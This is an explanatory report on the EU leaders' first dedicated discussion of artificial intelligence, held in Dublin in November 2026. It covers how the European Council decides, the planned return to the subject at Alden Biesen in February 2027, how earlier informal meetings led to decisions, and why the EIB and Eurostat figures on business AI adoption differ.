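# The EU's plan to return to artificial intelligence at leader level in early 2027

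## What EU leaders agreed in Dublin, and how the European Council decides

On 13 November 2026 the leaders of the 27 European Union countries met in Dublin for their first discussion devoted to artificial intelligence (AI). They discussed how Europe could build and use more AI and rely less on foreign suppliers, and how AI might affect jobs, security and democracy. They also agreed to return to the subject in early 2027. The leaders could not pass laws or commit money in Dublin. But several expensive AI proposals are on their way to the leaders, whose backing will affect how fast each proposal goes ahead and, in some cases, whether it does.

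The leaders meet as the European Council, which sets the EU's political direction. Its president, António Costa, a former prime minister of Portugal, calls the meetings, proposes the agenda and reports to the press afterwards. Ursula von der Leyen also takes part as president of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

### The planned return in February 2027

Costa announced the return to AI after the Dublin talks, and news reports gave two versions of what he said. *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026), a round-up by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Costa called for oversight of AI and for countries to work together on governing it, and added that the EU "would revisit the issue" in February 2027. "The issue" could mean AI as a whole, or only the rules and oversight for it. *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe's AI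 Capacity in Dublin* (2026), from the business site EconoTimes, reports Costa as saying that EU leaders "would return to AI at their meeting in Alden Biesen" on 5 February 2027. A second EconoTimes article, *EU Leaders Put Investment and AI Value Chains at Center* (2026), published later on the same day as the first, gives the same date and place and also does not limit the subject to governance.

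The broad reading fits better. Alden Biesen is a castle in eastern Belgium where the leaders met in February 2026 to talk about the economy, so a discussion there that left out investment and industry would be strange. The economic half of the Dublin agenda is also unfinished. Costa said at the meeting that Europe needed significant additional funding, but nobody settled where it would come from.

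The February meeting will most likely be informal, judging by its location. Formal European Councils normally take place in Brussels, but this meeting is planned for the castle of Alden Biesen, where leaders held an informal retreat on 12 February 2026. Costa called that retreat "a strategic brainstorming session", as Papunen (2026) noted in a preview for the European Parliament's research service. People in Brussels use the name "the European Council" for the group of leaders as well as for its formal sessions, so an EconoTimes report that "the European Council" would return to AI there does not settle whether the meeting will be formal.

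The date may still need confirming. Costa's office announced the 2026 retreat in October and again in December but confirmed the day only on 6 January, five weeks ahead, according to Agence Europe's *Informal retreat of EU27 to be held 12 February at Alden Biesen* (2026). The detailed agenda comes even later, and Costa sent out the one for Dublin ten days before the meeting. If he does the same for Alden Biesen, the leaders will learn in late January 2027 how much of their day there is set aside for AI.

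"Agreed" also slightly overstates what happened, because the leaders adopted no joint text committing them to a second discussion. The commitment is Costa's public statement, which carries weight mainly because he draws up the agenda.

### Who decides what in the EU

To have legal force, an AI measure must pass through three other institutions. The European Commission drafts it, because nearly all EU laws must start there. The draft then goes to both the Council of the European Union and the European Parliament. The Council, often called the Council of ministers, consists of one minister from each national government, chosen according to the subject, such as digital ministers for a law on cloud computing or finance ministers for a tax. EU citizens directly elect the members of Parliament. The ministers and Parliament each amend the text, negotiate a common version, and vote on it. Among the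 ministers, most laws need the support of at least 15 of the 27 countries, together holding at least 65% of the EU's population.

On 3 June 2026 the Commission took the first of these steps by publishing a package of two proposed laws, the Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act, and two strategy papers. The EU's digital ministers were due to discuss the package in Luxembourg the following week, according to IIEA's *EU Review* (2026), a digest from an Irish think tank. The European Council has no formal role in that procedure. The EU treaties task it with setting general directions and priorities and expressly bar it from legislating.

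The European Council acts through written conclusions, which the leaders adopt at the end of a formal meeting. They can use these to ask the Commission to propose a law by a certain month, or to tell their own ministers to finish a negotiation. These texts are not laws, and nobody can go to court because a government ignored them. Conclusions carry weight because the leaders are the bosses of the ministers who will vote on the law, and because the Commission seldom ignores a joint request from 27 governments.

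The leaders adopt conclusions by consensus, so a single objection can hold up a text or water it down. On Ukraine, for example, they went from March 2025 to June 2026 without joint conclusions of all 27 countries (Drachenberg, Papunen and Zamponi, *Outcome of the European Council meeting, 18‑19 June 2026*, 2026).

The EU's long-term budget, its seven-year spending plan, follows a different process. The Commission proposes the plan, the ministers must approve it unanimously, and the Parliament can then accept or reject it but not amend it. Because every government has a veto, the presidents and prime ministers do the real bargaining. The next plan covers 2028 to 2034 and would contain much of the new EU money for AI, so it is the part of the AI agenda that the European Council comes closest to deciding itself.

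Some of what the leaders discussed in Dublin needs no EU procedure. A national government can introduce AI in its tax office or retrain its civil servants without waiting for the EU to act. On those points, the discussion can have an effect if some leaders act on it at home.

An informal meeting brings together the same leaders as a formal European Council meeting but does not adopt conclusions. The Irish Presidency of the Council of the EU wrote in *Informal meeting of EU Heads of State or Government* that the informal format in Dublin was meant to support "open political discussion and strategic reflection". The European Parliament's *Outcome of the 12 February 2026 EU leaders' competitiveness retreat* (2026) notes that, "as usual", leaders adopted no formal conclusions at the Alden Biesen retreat. Costa sometimes sums up such a meeting aloud, as he did in *Oral conclusions drawn by President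 António Costa* (2026) after an emergency discussion about the United States and Greenland in January, but a spoken summary is only the chair's account of the mood among leaders. A prime minister who kept quiet in Dublin has not agreed to any text and can argue the opposite at the next formal meeting.

That freedom is also why leaders find informal meetings useful. They can test a position without having to defend the exact wording of a draft, and Costa can find out where agreement is possible before he proposes a text. In his *Remarks by President António Costa at the press conference* (2026), he said the February 2026 retreat had "paved the way" for concrete actions at the formal meeting in March.

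The presidency of the Council of ministers is a separate office that EU countries hold in turn for six months each. Ireland holds it in the second half of 2026. The presidency chairs most ministers' meetings and steers the negotiations on draft laws. At the start of the Irish term, Costa described the role as "steward of the Council agenda" (*Speech by President António Costa at the opening ceremony*). The role does not include chairing leaders' meetings, so Micheál Martin, the Irish prime minister, hosted the Dublin meeting and Costa chaired it.

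### How the leaders came to meet on AI

The first news of a leaders' debate came in July 2026. According to Stratfor's *EU* (2026), a note by a geopolitical risk company, the news site Politico reported on 21 July that Costa planned to hold it at one of the year's three remaining summits, in October, November or December. Semafor reported that Politico attributed the timing to AI having become a matter of "national security and geopolitical influence", as well as of regulation, since the EU passed its AI Act in 2024.

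That argument had gained some force in June, when Washington cut off all foreign access to the most powerful models of the American developer Anthropic for two weeks. The cut-off alarmed Europeans about their dependence on American technology, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026), published when Costa announced the Dublin agenda.

Costa chose the informal meeting in Dublin that the Irish government had long planned for 13 November. A debate there would not end in written conclusions, as one at the regular December summit could have, so the leaders' first discussion of AI was bound to be exploratory.

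Costa sent the invitation on 3 November, under the title *Informal meeting of Heads of State or Government of 13 November 2026* (Costa, 2026). He argued that, with AI developing so quickly, "a first dedicated discussion, at leaders’ level, is now needed" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026). That evening he posted a shorter version on X. According to The Brussels Times (2026), he said the focus would be how the EU could strengthen its competitiveness and "AI sovereignty" and contribute to international cooperation on AI governance. EU politicians use "sovereignty" to mean the ability to use and develop key technology without relying on suppliers that a foreign government could cut off.

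*Europe’s AI Future and Security Challenges Take Center Stage at Dublin Summit* (Carolan, 2026) described the two-part agenda that accompanied the letter. The first part covered competitiveness and sovereignty, particularly how the EU could become a "leading and sovereign player" in the AI value chain, which runs from chips and electricity to finished software. The second covered risks, safety and security, and what Europe could add to international cooperation on governing the most advanced AI. Carolan saw this division as reflecting a tension throughout EU technology policy. After spending about a decade passing laws to control technology companies, the EU now worries that it has too few successful AI companies of its own. Ireland has made simpler regulation central to its presidency.

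The leaders also received a steering note, a short background paper meant to focus the discussion. According to the note, as EconoTimes summarised it, companies based outside Europe supply the main ingredients of AI:

- computing power
- cloud services
- chips
- software
- advanced models

The note linked stronger European capacity to public and private investment, new infrastructure, and affordable clean energy. It said that European investors had yet to match some of the large, high-risk investments the field requires, and that money from outside the EU often filled the gap. It said the EU's next long-term budget could play a decisive role in addressing this, above all through its proposed European Competitiveness Fund, which would support technology and industry.

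The note thus steered the leaders towards a budget they already disagreed about. Stanciuc reported on the day of the meeting that the EU's plan for seven AI gigafactories (very large data centres for training and running advanced models) had stalled, partly because governments were fighting over competitiveness spending for 2028–2034.

### The two sessions in Dublin

The meeting took place at the Convention Centre Dublin, a day after about 50 European leaders had gathered there for the European Political Community, a wider forum that includes non-EU countries. Costa had invited one guest for each half of the AI agenda.

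Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, joined the session on competitiveness. Many regard Mistral as Europe's leading developer of AI models, though its technology lags behind that of American and Chinese rivals. Xinhua's *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026) described his subject beforehand as Europe's position in the global AI landscape. The leaders discussed how to finance AI development, reduce critical dependencies, and get more companies and public administrations to use AI.

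The session on society and safety included Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks that underlies modern AI. He left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the technology's risks. According to EconoTimes, the session covered fundamental rights and children's rights, democratic processes, labour markets, the concentration of market power, cybersecurity and the safety of AI systems.

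The day produced a set of statements by individuals. Costa said that Europe had to speed up its use of AI and mobilise more public and private investment. He also said, "Without trust, AI strategy cannot succeed." Von der Leyen said technological sovereignty would cost at least €500 billion and promised a financing proposal at the next meeting. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, called for faster decisions and announced a gathering of technology leaders in Paris. These positions are compatible, but the leaders did not have to settle who would pay. EconoTimes pointed out that their account of the meeting did not specify how governments and private investors would split the cost of building European capacity.

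### The dispute over Ukraine

The leaders also had Ukraine to deal with that day. The Euronews report *Ukraine envoy row hijacks EU leaders’ first AI summit* (2026), published that morning before they met, predicted that an argument over who should speak for Europe in the Ukraine peace talks would dominate. US envoys had recently held talks with Vladimir Putin in Moscow, other talks had taken place in Abu Dhabi, and European governments feared a settlement in which they had little say.

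The subject was added to the programme in stages. The European Council's one-line description of the 3 November invitation mentions only artificial intelligence. Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister, then asked for a discussion of Europe's representation, and Costa confirmed her request in a reply dated 5 November, according to EconoTimes' *Costa Says EU Leaders Agreed on Ukraine Talks Team in Dublin* (2026). Stanciuc instead attributed the addition to the arrival in Dublin of two American envoys, Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner, to meet the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy. The dates suggest their visit made an existing item more urgent. By the time of the meeting, the European Council's page *Informal meeting of heads of state or government* (2026) listed the topics as AI and support for Ukraine.

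*UE escolhe esta sexta-feira representantes nas negociações com a Rússia* (Pereira, 2026) reported that day that Portugal's prime minister, Luís Montenegro, had suggested Costa himself or José Manuel Durão Barroso, a former president of the Commission, as envoy. Costa instead announced a team made up of the EU institutions, France, Germany, Italy, Poland and the United Kingdom. He said the leaders had agreed on it, but the European Council's written summary described it as a proposal. The status of the day's most concrete result was therefore uncertain, as is typical when a meeting ends without an adopted text.

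Euronews' afternoon report, *EU leaders discuss how to boost Europe's AI industry* (2026), confirmed that the leaders still discussed AI with both guests despite the row. But the row took up time and press attention, and a war could do the same to a second meeting on AI in February.

### The calendar from November 2026 to 2027

The Dublin meeting fell near the end of what the Commission and the Irish Presidency called European AI Innovation Month. The month had opened in Dublin on 14 October with the International AI Summit, a separate event for industry, researchers and officials. It was to close in Brussels on 17 November with the Apply AI Summit, according to the Irish Presidency's page *International AI Summit* and *European AI Innovation Month*, a notice from the Czech public agency DZS.

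The formal European Council of 26–27 November dealt mainly with the long-term budget. EUalive's *EU leaders end marathon summit without budget deal* (2026) reported that the leaders failed to reach a deal after nearly 15 hours. They postponed the discussion to their regular December summit.

| Date | Step | Position on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2026 | Apply AI Summit, Brussels and online | Date that the Commission and the Irish Presidency set in advance |
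| 26–27 November 2026 | European Council (formal) | Took place; no agreement on the 2028–2034 budget |
| 30 November 2026 | Blueprint for industrial AI, meaning AI in sectors such as manufacturing, health, transport and farming | A Special Envoy's plan |
| 2 December 2026 | "Tech Creators" meeting of European technology leaders, Paris | Date that Macron announced in Dublin; he and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, were to host it |
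| December 2026 | European Council (formal) | Still to come; leaders will try again to agree on the budget |
| 1 January 2027 | Presidency of the Council of ministers passes from Ireland to Lithuania | Follows the fixed rota |
| 5 February 2027 | Leaders' meeting at Alden Biesen, with AI on the agenda | Planned; EconoTimes reported the exact date, Xinhua only the month |
| 2027 | Social Summit, with AI's effects on society as a central theme | Planned; Costa gave the year but no day in the reports of his Dublin remarks |

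The December summit is the most important step for AI before February. Macron has warned that the French presidential election will leave him unable to decide on the budget after 31 December. Costa was due to present a revised proposal within days of the November meeting. Unless leaders reach a deal in December, they will discuss their AI ambitions at Alden Biesen without knowing roughly how much EU money will be available from 2028. The Parliament, which already considers the proposed budget too small, must also consent to any deal.

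The change of presidency matters more for the laws than for the leaders' debate, which Costa will still chair. From January, Lithuanian ministers will chair most of the meetings where the Commission's AI proposals are negotiated, and Lithuania will decide how much time each proposal gets. Costa has continued to raise the subject since Dublin. In a Brussels speech in early December, he named steering technological change as one of EU leaders' three main responsibilities, alongside security and enlargement, and economic strength, according to The Brussels Times' *EU faces crossroads on enlargement, AI, and economy, Costa warns* (2026).

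## How two earlier informal meetings led to decisions

Costa has recently used two informal meetings to prepare formal ones. Leaders discussed defence and Ukraine in Copenhagen in October 2025, and the economy at Alden Biesen in February 2026. Both times they adopted written conclusions within five weeks. Laws and money took much longer, and some of what the leaders asked for had still not arrived in autumn 2026.

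### From Alden Biesen to the March 2026 deadlines

At the retreat of 12 February 2026, EU leaders discussed how European companies could compete better with American and Chinese ones. Costa said afterwards that the leaders all wanted to keep simplifying EU rules, stay open to trade with a wider range of partners, and speed up the Savings and Investments Union, a plan to steer European savings into European companies. He said they also all wanted progress within the year on a "28th regime", a set of EU company rules that a firm could choose instead of one country's national law.

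Costa chose weaker words on other subjects. He "heard agreement" that telecoms companies should have more freedom to merge if they then invested more, and sensed "broad agreement" on favouring European products in some strategic sectors. AI came up only in a list of industries worth protecting, which included defence and space. He promised "concrete commitments and timelines" at the formal meeting in March.

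That meeting took place on 19 March, five weeks later. By then a war in the Middle East was driving up energy costs, which largely overshadowed the debate on competitiveness, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 want to accelerate competitiveness reforms and have set deadlines* (2026). The leaders still repeated the Alden Biesen guidelines in writing and added dates. Reuters (2026) reported that they had never before set deadlines for improving the single market of 450 million consumers. The European Council (2026) named the whole programme "One Europe, One Market" in its conclusions and set the end of 2027 as the final deadline.

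Leaders had narrowed some of February's ideas by March. Their March paragraph on mergers does not mention telecoms, and in it they asked only that the EU's review of its merger guidelines keep competition effective. Costa had said in February that leaders needed "a conversation" about public investment in the budget talks, but the March measures on investment deal with banks, capital markets and a digital euro. The leaders also asked the Commission to map Europe's dependencies in strategic sectors by the end of 2026 and invited it to present a technological sovereignty package, without giving a date for the package. The Commission published it on 3 June, eleven weeks later.

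On 24 April the Parliament, the Council of Ministers and the Commission signed a joint roadmap with a target date for each law. In *Europe has a plan to strengthen its economy* (2026), the Italian think tank AREL called the declaration behind the roadmap the most concrete framework for single market reform since the Single European Act of the 1980s. AREL also noted that the final language was softer, and argued that only progress on each law would show whether governments were still committed or already retreating.

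### Which deadlines the EU met

Most dates in the table below come from the European Commission's *One Europe, One Market roadmap*, a public tracker that the Commission last updated on 14 October. The date of the agreement on posted workers comes from the Council of the EU's *Boosting EU competitiveness*.

| What the leaders asked for in March 2026 | Deadline | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
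| Simpler online declaration for firms sending workers to another EU country | June 2026 | Ministers and Parliament agreed on 23 June |
| AI omnibus, a law amending the AI Act | July 2026 | Adopted on 29 June |
| Commission review of the EU carbon market | July 2026 | Commission presented it in July |
| Commission report on the competitiveness of banks | Summer 2026 | Commission published it on 17 July |
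| Commission proposal on recognising qualifications across borders | Autumn 2026 | Commission presented it on 15 September |
| Electricity grids package | End of 2026 | Provisional deals in November and December |
| EU Inc., the 28th regime for companies | End of 2026 | Ministers adopted a negotiating position on 23 October |
| Industrial Accelerator Act, which would favour European products in public purchasing | End of 2026 | Ministers still debating it on 3 December |
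| Digital euro and several capital-market laws | End of 2026 | Still awaiting adoption on 14 October |

The EU met the five deadlines that fell between June and the autumn, but three of them only required the Commission to publish something. The harder tasks, which require ministers and Parliament to agree on a text, are mostly due at the end of the year, and the EU's record on them is much weaker. Even the leaders' unanimous support for the Savings and Investments Union in February did not help much, as its main laws were still under negotiation in mid-October.

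The grids package came closest to meeting the deadline. Negotiators reached a provisional deal on faster permits in November (EUbusiness, *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on grid package*, 2026) and another on network planning in early December (EUbusiness, *EU agrees deal on new EU energy infrastructure rules*, 2026). The Industrial Accelerator Act was further behind, and ministers held another debate on it four weeks before the deadline (Council of the EU, *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)*, 2026).

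EU leaders reviewed progress in June and again in October, when they asked for more ambition and speed. They singled out the company regime, the Industrial Accelerator Act and the grids package, according to The Brussels Times' *EU leaders push for deeper reforms to tackle energy costs* (2026).

### EU Inc., step by step

EU Inc. shows how slowly an item can move even when every leader supports it. Before the retreat, the European Council (2025) had asked the Commission in October 2025 to propose such a regime "without delay", and von der Leyen had outlined it at the World Economic Forum in early 2026. Eleven days after the retreat, Euronews (2026) reported that the Commission aimed to publish its proposal before the leaders met in March.

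The Commission presented its EU Inc proposal on 18 March, five weeks after the retreat and one day before the formal meeting. The leaders could therefore refer to a finished proposal in their conclusions and give ministers and Parliament until the end of 2026 to agree on it. Ministers took seven months to settle their own negotiating position. According to the Council of the EU's *EU Inc* (2026), they adopted it on 23 October 2026, exactly a year after the leaders had called for action "without delay".

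The EU Inc. proposal changed during negotiations. Ministers kept online registration within two days for at most €100. They left out a central EU register that start-up advocates consider essential, according to EconoTimes' *EU Council Negotiating Position Omits Proposed Central Register for EU Inc* (2026). A week earlier, the people who first proposed EU Inc. had warned that negotiations had gutted it, according to Tech.eu's *EU Inc* (2026). In late October, more than eight months after the retreat, EU Inc. was still a proposal.

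The AI omnibus went faster. The leaders called for a package simplifying digital rules in October 2025, and the Commission proposed one four weeks later, on 19 November. In March 2026 the leaders set July as the deadline for the AI part, which became law on 29 June, eight months after their request. But the omnibus only amended an existing law, and governments had reason to hurry because the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems would otherwise have started in August 2026. The retreat also took place midway through this process, so it was at most partly responsible for the outcome.

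### Copenhagen and "decision time"

The leaders met in Copenhagen on 1 October 2025, after incursions into the airspace of Denmark, Poland and Estonia. According to Costa, they broadly supported several flagship defence projects, including a European Drone Wall and an Eastern Flank Watch. They also began discussing how to find more money for Ukraine. Costa said the meeting had served to prepare decisions and the formal European Council three weeks later would be "decision time".

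On 23 October Costa announced that the leaders had delivered "on all fronts", which was a fair description for defence. The leaders told national governments to finish setting up "capability coalitions", groups of countries that develop a particular kind of military equipment together, by the end of 2025, with projects to start in the first half of 2026. In their conclusions, they called for anti-drone and air defence projects in general, without naming the Drone Wall or the Eastern Flank Watch. According to the March 2026 conclusions, all the coalitions were in place by then, and the leaders urged governments to prepare concrete projects for launch.

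A set of defence laws took longer. In October 2025 the leaders asked for agreement by the end of the year on the Defence Readiness Omnibus, which speeds up permits for defence projects and simplifies joint purchasing. Negotiations had already begun. The deadline passed, and in March 2026 the leaders asked again, this time "as a matter of urgency". Parliament and ministers reached a deal in June, as EUbusiness' *EU strikes deal to strengthen Europe's defence readiness* (2026) reported. The laws were in place on 9 October 2026, a year after the Copenhagen meeting.

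The leaders decided less on Ukraine. They agreed on new sanctions against Russia and promised to cover Ukraine's financial needs for 2026 and 2027, but could not agree on how to do so. Drachenberg, Papunen and Vieira Ferreira (2025), writing for the European Parliament's research service, called the outcome on Ukraine "mixed".

The European Council (2025) then invited the Commission to present funding options for Ukraine, in a text that 26 of the 27 leaders supported. The best-known idea was a €140 billion loan using Russian central bank assets that the EU had frozen. Belgium raised concerns, and the leaders did not endorse the plan, according to Reuters' *EU pledges financial aid to Ukraine but demurs on Russian assets plan* (2025). Arab News' *EU takes small step toward using Russian assets for Ukraine* (2025) reported that they had postponed the decision until December.

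On 18 December, eight weeks after "decision time", the European Council (2025) agreed on a €90 billion loan for Ukraine. Ukraine was still waiting for the money on 19 March 2026, more than five months after the first discussion in Copenhagen. The Hungarian prime minister, Viktor Orbán, was blocking the loan, according to European Pravda's *European Council adopts conclusions on Ukraine without Orbán and Fico's signatures* (2026), while 25 other leaders welcomed the December decision in writing.

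### What the precedents suggest for AI

If AI follows the same route, the leaders will discuss it at Alden Biesen on 5 February 2027 and adopt conclusions at their next formal meeting, which is usually in March. A law they first request there would arrive around November 2027 if it moved as fast as the AI omnibus, and in 2028 or later if it moved at the pace of EU Inc.

The leaders could have a quicker effect on laws already under negotiation by setting or repeating deadlines. The joint roadmap, which the Council of the EU circulated as *One Europe, One Market Roadmap* (2026), sets a target of the second quarter of 2027 for agreement on the new Chips Act and the last quarter of that year for the Cloud and AI Development Act. Even that official timetable allows well over a year between the Commission's proposal and a deal.

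Two cases are a weak basis for a forecast, though, and the Dublin meeting has already broken the pattern. In Copenhagen and at the first Alden Biesen retreat, Costa pointed the leaders to a formal meeting three or five weeks away. After Dublin, the regular December summit was only weeks away, but he pointed them to another gathering at Alden Biesen, twelve weeks later. The leaders may not have been ready to decide. Costa may also have wanted to wait for the Commission's financing proposal and a deal on the long-term budget.

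Defence offers a partial parallel. Costa said the October 2025 decisions closed a cycle he had opened with an informal "brainstorming" that February. In between, the leaders agreed on priority military capabilities at a formal meeting in March and met informally again in Copenhagen. So a subject can return to an informal meeting and still end in decisions. But unlike defence, AI could have two informal discussions in a row with no agreed text in between.

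The leaders can also write conclusions on AI without holding an informal debate first. In March 2026, eight months before Dublin, they set the deadline for the AI omnibus and called for a ban on AI systems that create non-consensual intimate images. They could likewise add a paragraph on AI to their December conclusions instead of waiting for February.

The Ukraine loan may be the best guide to how decisions on AI funding could go. The leaders accepted the need within three weeks and agreed on the sum eight weeks later, but one government then held up the loan. A single government could hold up the AI money in the 2028–2034 budget in the same way.

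## How many EU businesses use AI: the 37% figure

The leaders in Dublin discussed how to get more companies using AI. Von der Leyen told reporters afterwards that Europe already had strengths in this area, and that 37% of European companies and 66% of Finnish ones use AI in their work, according to B.T.'s *Von der Leyen* (2026), a news agency report in a Danish newspaper. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, puts the European share much lower, at about 20% in 2025, and ranks Denmark first instead of Finland.

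The 37% figure is roughly the share of business output that comes from firms using generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The 20% figure is the share of firms, most of them small, that use AI of any kind.

### What von der Leyen argued

Von der Leyen used the figures to argue that Europe is not simply losing, even though American and Chinese companies have built the most advanced models. She added that Europe creates more AI start-ups than the United States and that its manufacturers hold huge amounts of high-quality data that could be used to build practical tools. She said Europe lacks large-scale investment in chips and computing power.

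In September she had told the European Parliament that Europe did not have to develop the leading technology itself to get the most value from AI. She said AI had to move off the screen and into factories and hospital wards. B.T.'s *Von der Leyen vil bruge industridata til at få Europa frem i AI-kapløb* (2026) quoted two Danish professors who disagreed about this. Thomas Bolander, who studies AI at the Technical University of Denmark, called it dangerous not to control the whole supply chain. He expects many algorithmic breakthroughs that could make models stronger while using less energy. Mikkel Flyverbom of Copenhagen Business School was relieved to hear a politician question the race. He thinks it would be extremely expensive and that Europe would lose anyway. He acknowledges a risk of dependence, but argues that Europe can now adapt American technology more cheaply than it could have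 developed its own.

### The European Investment Bank's survey

Both of von der Leyen's numbers match the 2025 investment survey by the European Investment Bank (EIB), the EU's long-term lender. The results come from telephone interviews with 11,990 EU firms and 801 American ones between April and July 2025, according to the EIB's overview (2025), so the figures were more than fifteen months old when she cited them.

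Interviewers asked about the company's "systematic use of generative AI tools to improve processes", giving ChatGPT, Bard and Copilot as examples. They then asked whether it invests in such tools in any of several areas, such as customer service or marketing. These questions are narrower than asking whether a company uses AI, so a factory whose only AI is a camera system that spots faulty parts should answer no, as should a firm where a few employees use ChatGPT on their own initiative.

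The survey covers firms with at least five employees in four groups of industries:

- manufacturing
- construction
- infrastructure, which includes energy, transport and information technology
- services, which here means only shops, wholesalers, hotels and restaurants

Banks, law firms and consultancies are outside it.

Finland came first with 66%, followed by Denmark with 58% and the Netherlands with 55%. Greece was last with 19%, just below Italy with 20% and Hungary with 21%. Among the other large economies, Spain reached 50% and Germany 39%, but France, where the AI company Mistral is based, reached only 24%. The EIB has no 2024 figure for this question, so its survey doesn't show how fast use was growing.

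The American share was 36%, with a margin of error of more than five percentage points either way, so the survey shows no clear difference between the EU and the US. The EIB (2025) likewise concluded in its press summary that European companies were adopting generative AI at broadly the same pace as American ones.

Von der Leyen also said that Finland's share was more than double that of the United States, but on the EIB's figures it is about 1.8 times as high. She was also comparing Europe's best performer with the average for a continent-sized economy.

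Another result in the survey would have better supported her case for building on Europe's industrial data. A separate question covered big data analytics and AI of all kinds, and 48% of EU manufacturers said they used them, compared with 28% of American manufacturers. In the other three groups, EU and American firms were about level.

The survey offers much less support for her point about computing power. The 37% figure doesn't show whether start-ups need more chips to train advanced models, though they may well need them. European companies matched the American rate of adoption without the investment she was calling for, and the three tools that interviewers gave as examples are all American.

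### Eurostat's survey

Eurostat's figures give the share of businesses with ten or more employees that use at least one type of AI technology. These include technologies for analysing text, generating images or language, and converting speech into a form that computers can process. National statistics offices collect the businesses' answers.

In 2025, 20% of EU businesses used AI, up 6.5 points in a year and from 7.7% in 2021, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The most common use was analysing written language, which 11.8% of businesses did. The rate rose in almost every country, with the largest gains in Denmark, Finland and Lithuania, according to Digital Watch's *AI use grows among EU enterprises in 2025*. According to eTrade for all's *How can Europe's businesses catch up in the AI race?*, nearly 28% of businesses in Denmark used AI in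 2024, compared with 3% in Romania.

| | EIB, 2025 | Eurostat, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as use | Investing in generative AI tools for systematic use in at least one area | Using at least one type of AI technology |
| Smallest firms covered | 5 employees | 10 employees |
| Weighting | By value added, so firms that produce more count for more | Each firm counts equally |
| EU rate | 37% | 20% |
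| Highest | Finland 66%, Denmark 58%, Netherlands 55% | Denmark 42%, Finland 38%, Sweden 35% |
| Lowest | Greece 19%, Italy 20%, Hungary 21% | Romania 5.2%, Poland 8.4%, Bulgaria 8.5% |
| EU rate a year earlier | No figure | 13.5% |
| United States | 36% | Not covered |

### How weighting changes the result

Value added is the value of a firm's output minus the cost of the goods and services bought to make it. Suppose a country has ten firms. Two are large, each with €30 million of value added and 300 employees. The other eight are small, each with €5 million of value added and 75 employees. One large firm and one small firm use AI.

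| How the firms are counted | Firms using AI | All firms | Adoption rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm equally | 2 firms | 10 firms | 20% |
| By employees | 375 employees | 1,200 employees | 31% |
| By value added | €35 million | €100 million | 35% |

The answers are the same in all three rows. The choice of method also affects how much the rate changes when another firm starts using AI. If the second large firm starts, the rate rises by 10 points when firms count equally and by 30 points when they count by value added. If another small firm starts instead, the equal-count rate still rises by 10 points, but the value-added rate rises by only 5.

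The EIB's data follow a similar pattern. Among firms with fewer than 250 employees, 28% used generative AI, compared with 44% of larger firms. For these figures to average 37%, the larger firms must carry a little over half the weight, although they made up only 12% of the firms interviewed. Before weighting, 33% of EU firms (3,984 of 11,990) said they used generative AI.

Under Eurostat's method, small and medium-sized firms largely determine the overall rate, because they make up nearly all European companies. The Commission's Apply AI Strategy, in the version circulated by the Council of the EU, gives the earlier rate as 13.5% for all businesses and 12.6% for small and medium-sized ones. The two rates are close because they cover nearly the same companies.

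Weighting probably explains at least half of the gap between the EIB's 37% and Eurostat's 20%. If the EIB counted every firm equally, its EU figure would fall to around the 28% it found for smaller firms, and probably lower, since the smallest tend to use AI least. The rest of the gap is harder to explain, because Eurostat counts more kinds of AI and leaves out firms with five to nine employees, both of which should raise its rate. The EIB's choice of industries may matter, and companies that agree to a telephone interview about investment may be more active than average.

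The results for single countries need more caution than the EU totals. The EIB found that 30% of Romanian firms used generative AI, nearly six times Eurostat's rate for AI of any kind. It interviewed about 440 firms per country on average, roughly half as many as in the United States, so the margins of error are wider than for the US figure. Finland's eight-point lead over Denmark could be partly chance. But both surveys ranked these two countries in the top two, so their strong position is much more certain than their order.

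Weighting companies by value added is better for estimating how much of the economy AI could affect, while counting each company equally is better for finding out whether the typical company has started using it.

### What "using AI" leaves out

Both headline rates divide companies into users and non-users, so a hotel that drafts its newsletter with a chatbot counts the same as a manufacturer that has reorganised its whole production around AI. Euronews (2026) made a similar point about Eurostat's figures, noting that some European businesses are well into an AI transformation while others add one tool at a time.

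The EIB asked companies that use generative AI where they use it. In the EU, 55% used it in at least two areas of the business, compared with 81% in the United States.

| Area of use, among firms using generative AI | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Internal processes | 60% | 84% |
| Marketing and sales | 44% | 67% |
| Customer service | 31% | 47% |
| Product development | 25% | 21% |
| Human resources | 19% | 48% |

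Multiplying the two sets of rates gives the share of all firms that use generative AI in at least two areas, about 20% in the EU and 29% in the United States. The United States clearly leads once breadth of use is counted, despite the tie that von der Leyen could point to. Only 213 American firms answered this part, so the numbers are rough, but the gap is too wide to be explained by chance.

More recent evidence suggests that use has spread faster than benefits. In early December, Euronews' *AI benefits for businesses* (2026) reported on a new survey in which most EU firms said they used generative AI, but only 21% of those users had seen benefits so far. Many expected AI to cut costs rather than raise sales. A majority would be well above the EIB's 37% for 2025, but the surveys may have defined use differently, so the gap does not reliably measure growth.

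The EIB's next survey should be easier to compare. The EIB (2026) scheduled interviews with about 14,300 firms in the EU, the Western Balkans and the United States for March to June 2026. If interviewers repeated the generative AI question, the results would give the first year-on-year comparison.

### Does AI make European firms more productive?

The best estimate so far of AI's effect on labour productivity (output per worker) is a 4% gain. It comes from *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026), which combined the EIB's survey answers with company accounts for more than 12,000 firms in the EU and the United States.

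Well-managed firms tend to be more productive and may also adopt AI earlier, so comparing users with non-users could make the effects of good management look like effects of AI. Aldasoro and colleagues therefore assigned each European firm the adoption rate of similar American firms. That rate reflects how useful AI is to that type of business, but a European firm's own management cannot have influenced it. AI is more likely to be the cause if European firms are more productive where their American counterparts use more of it.

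This method could make the 4% too high. Some types of business may have adopted AI early in America and become more productive in Europe for an unrelated reason, such as better ordinary software.

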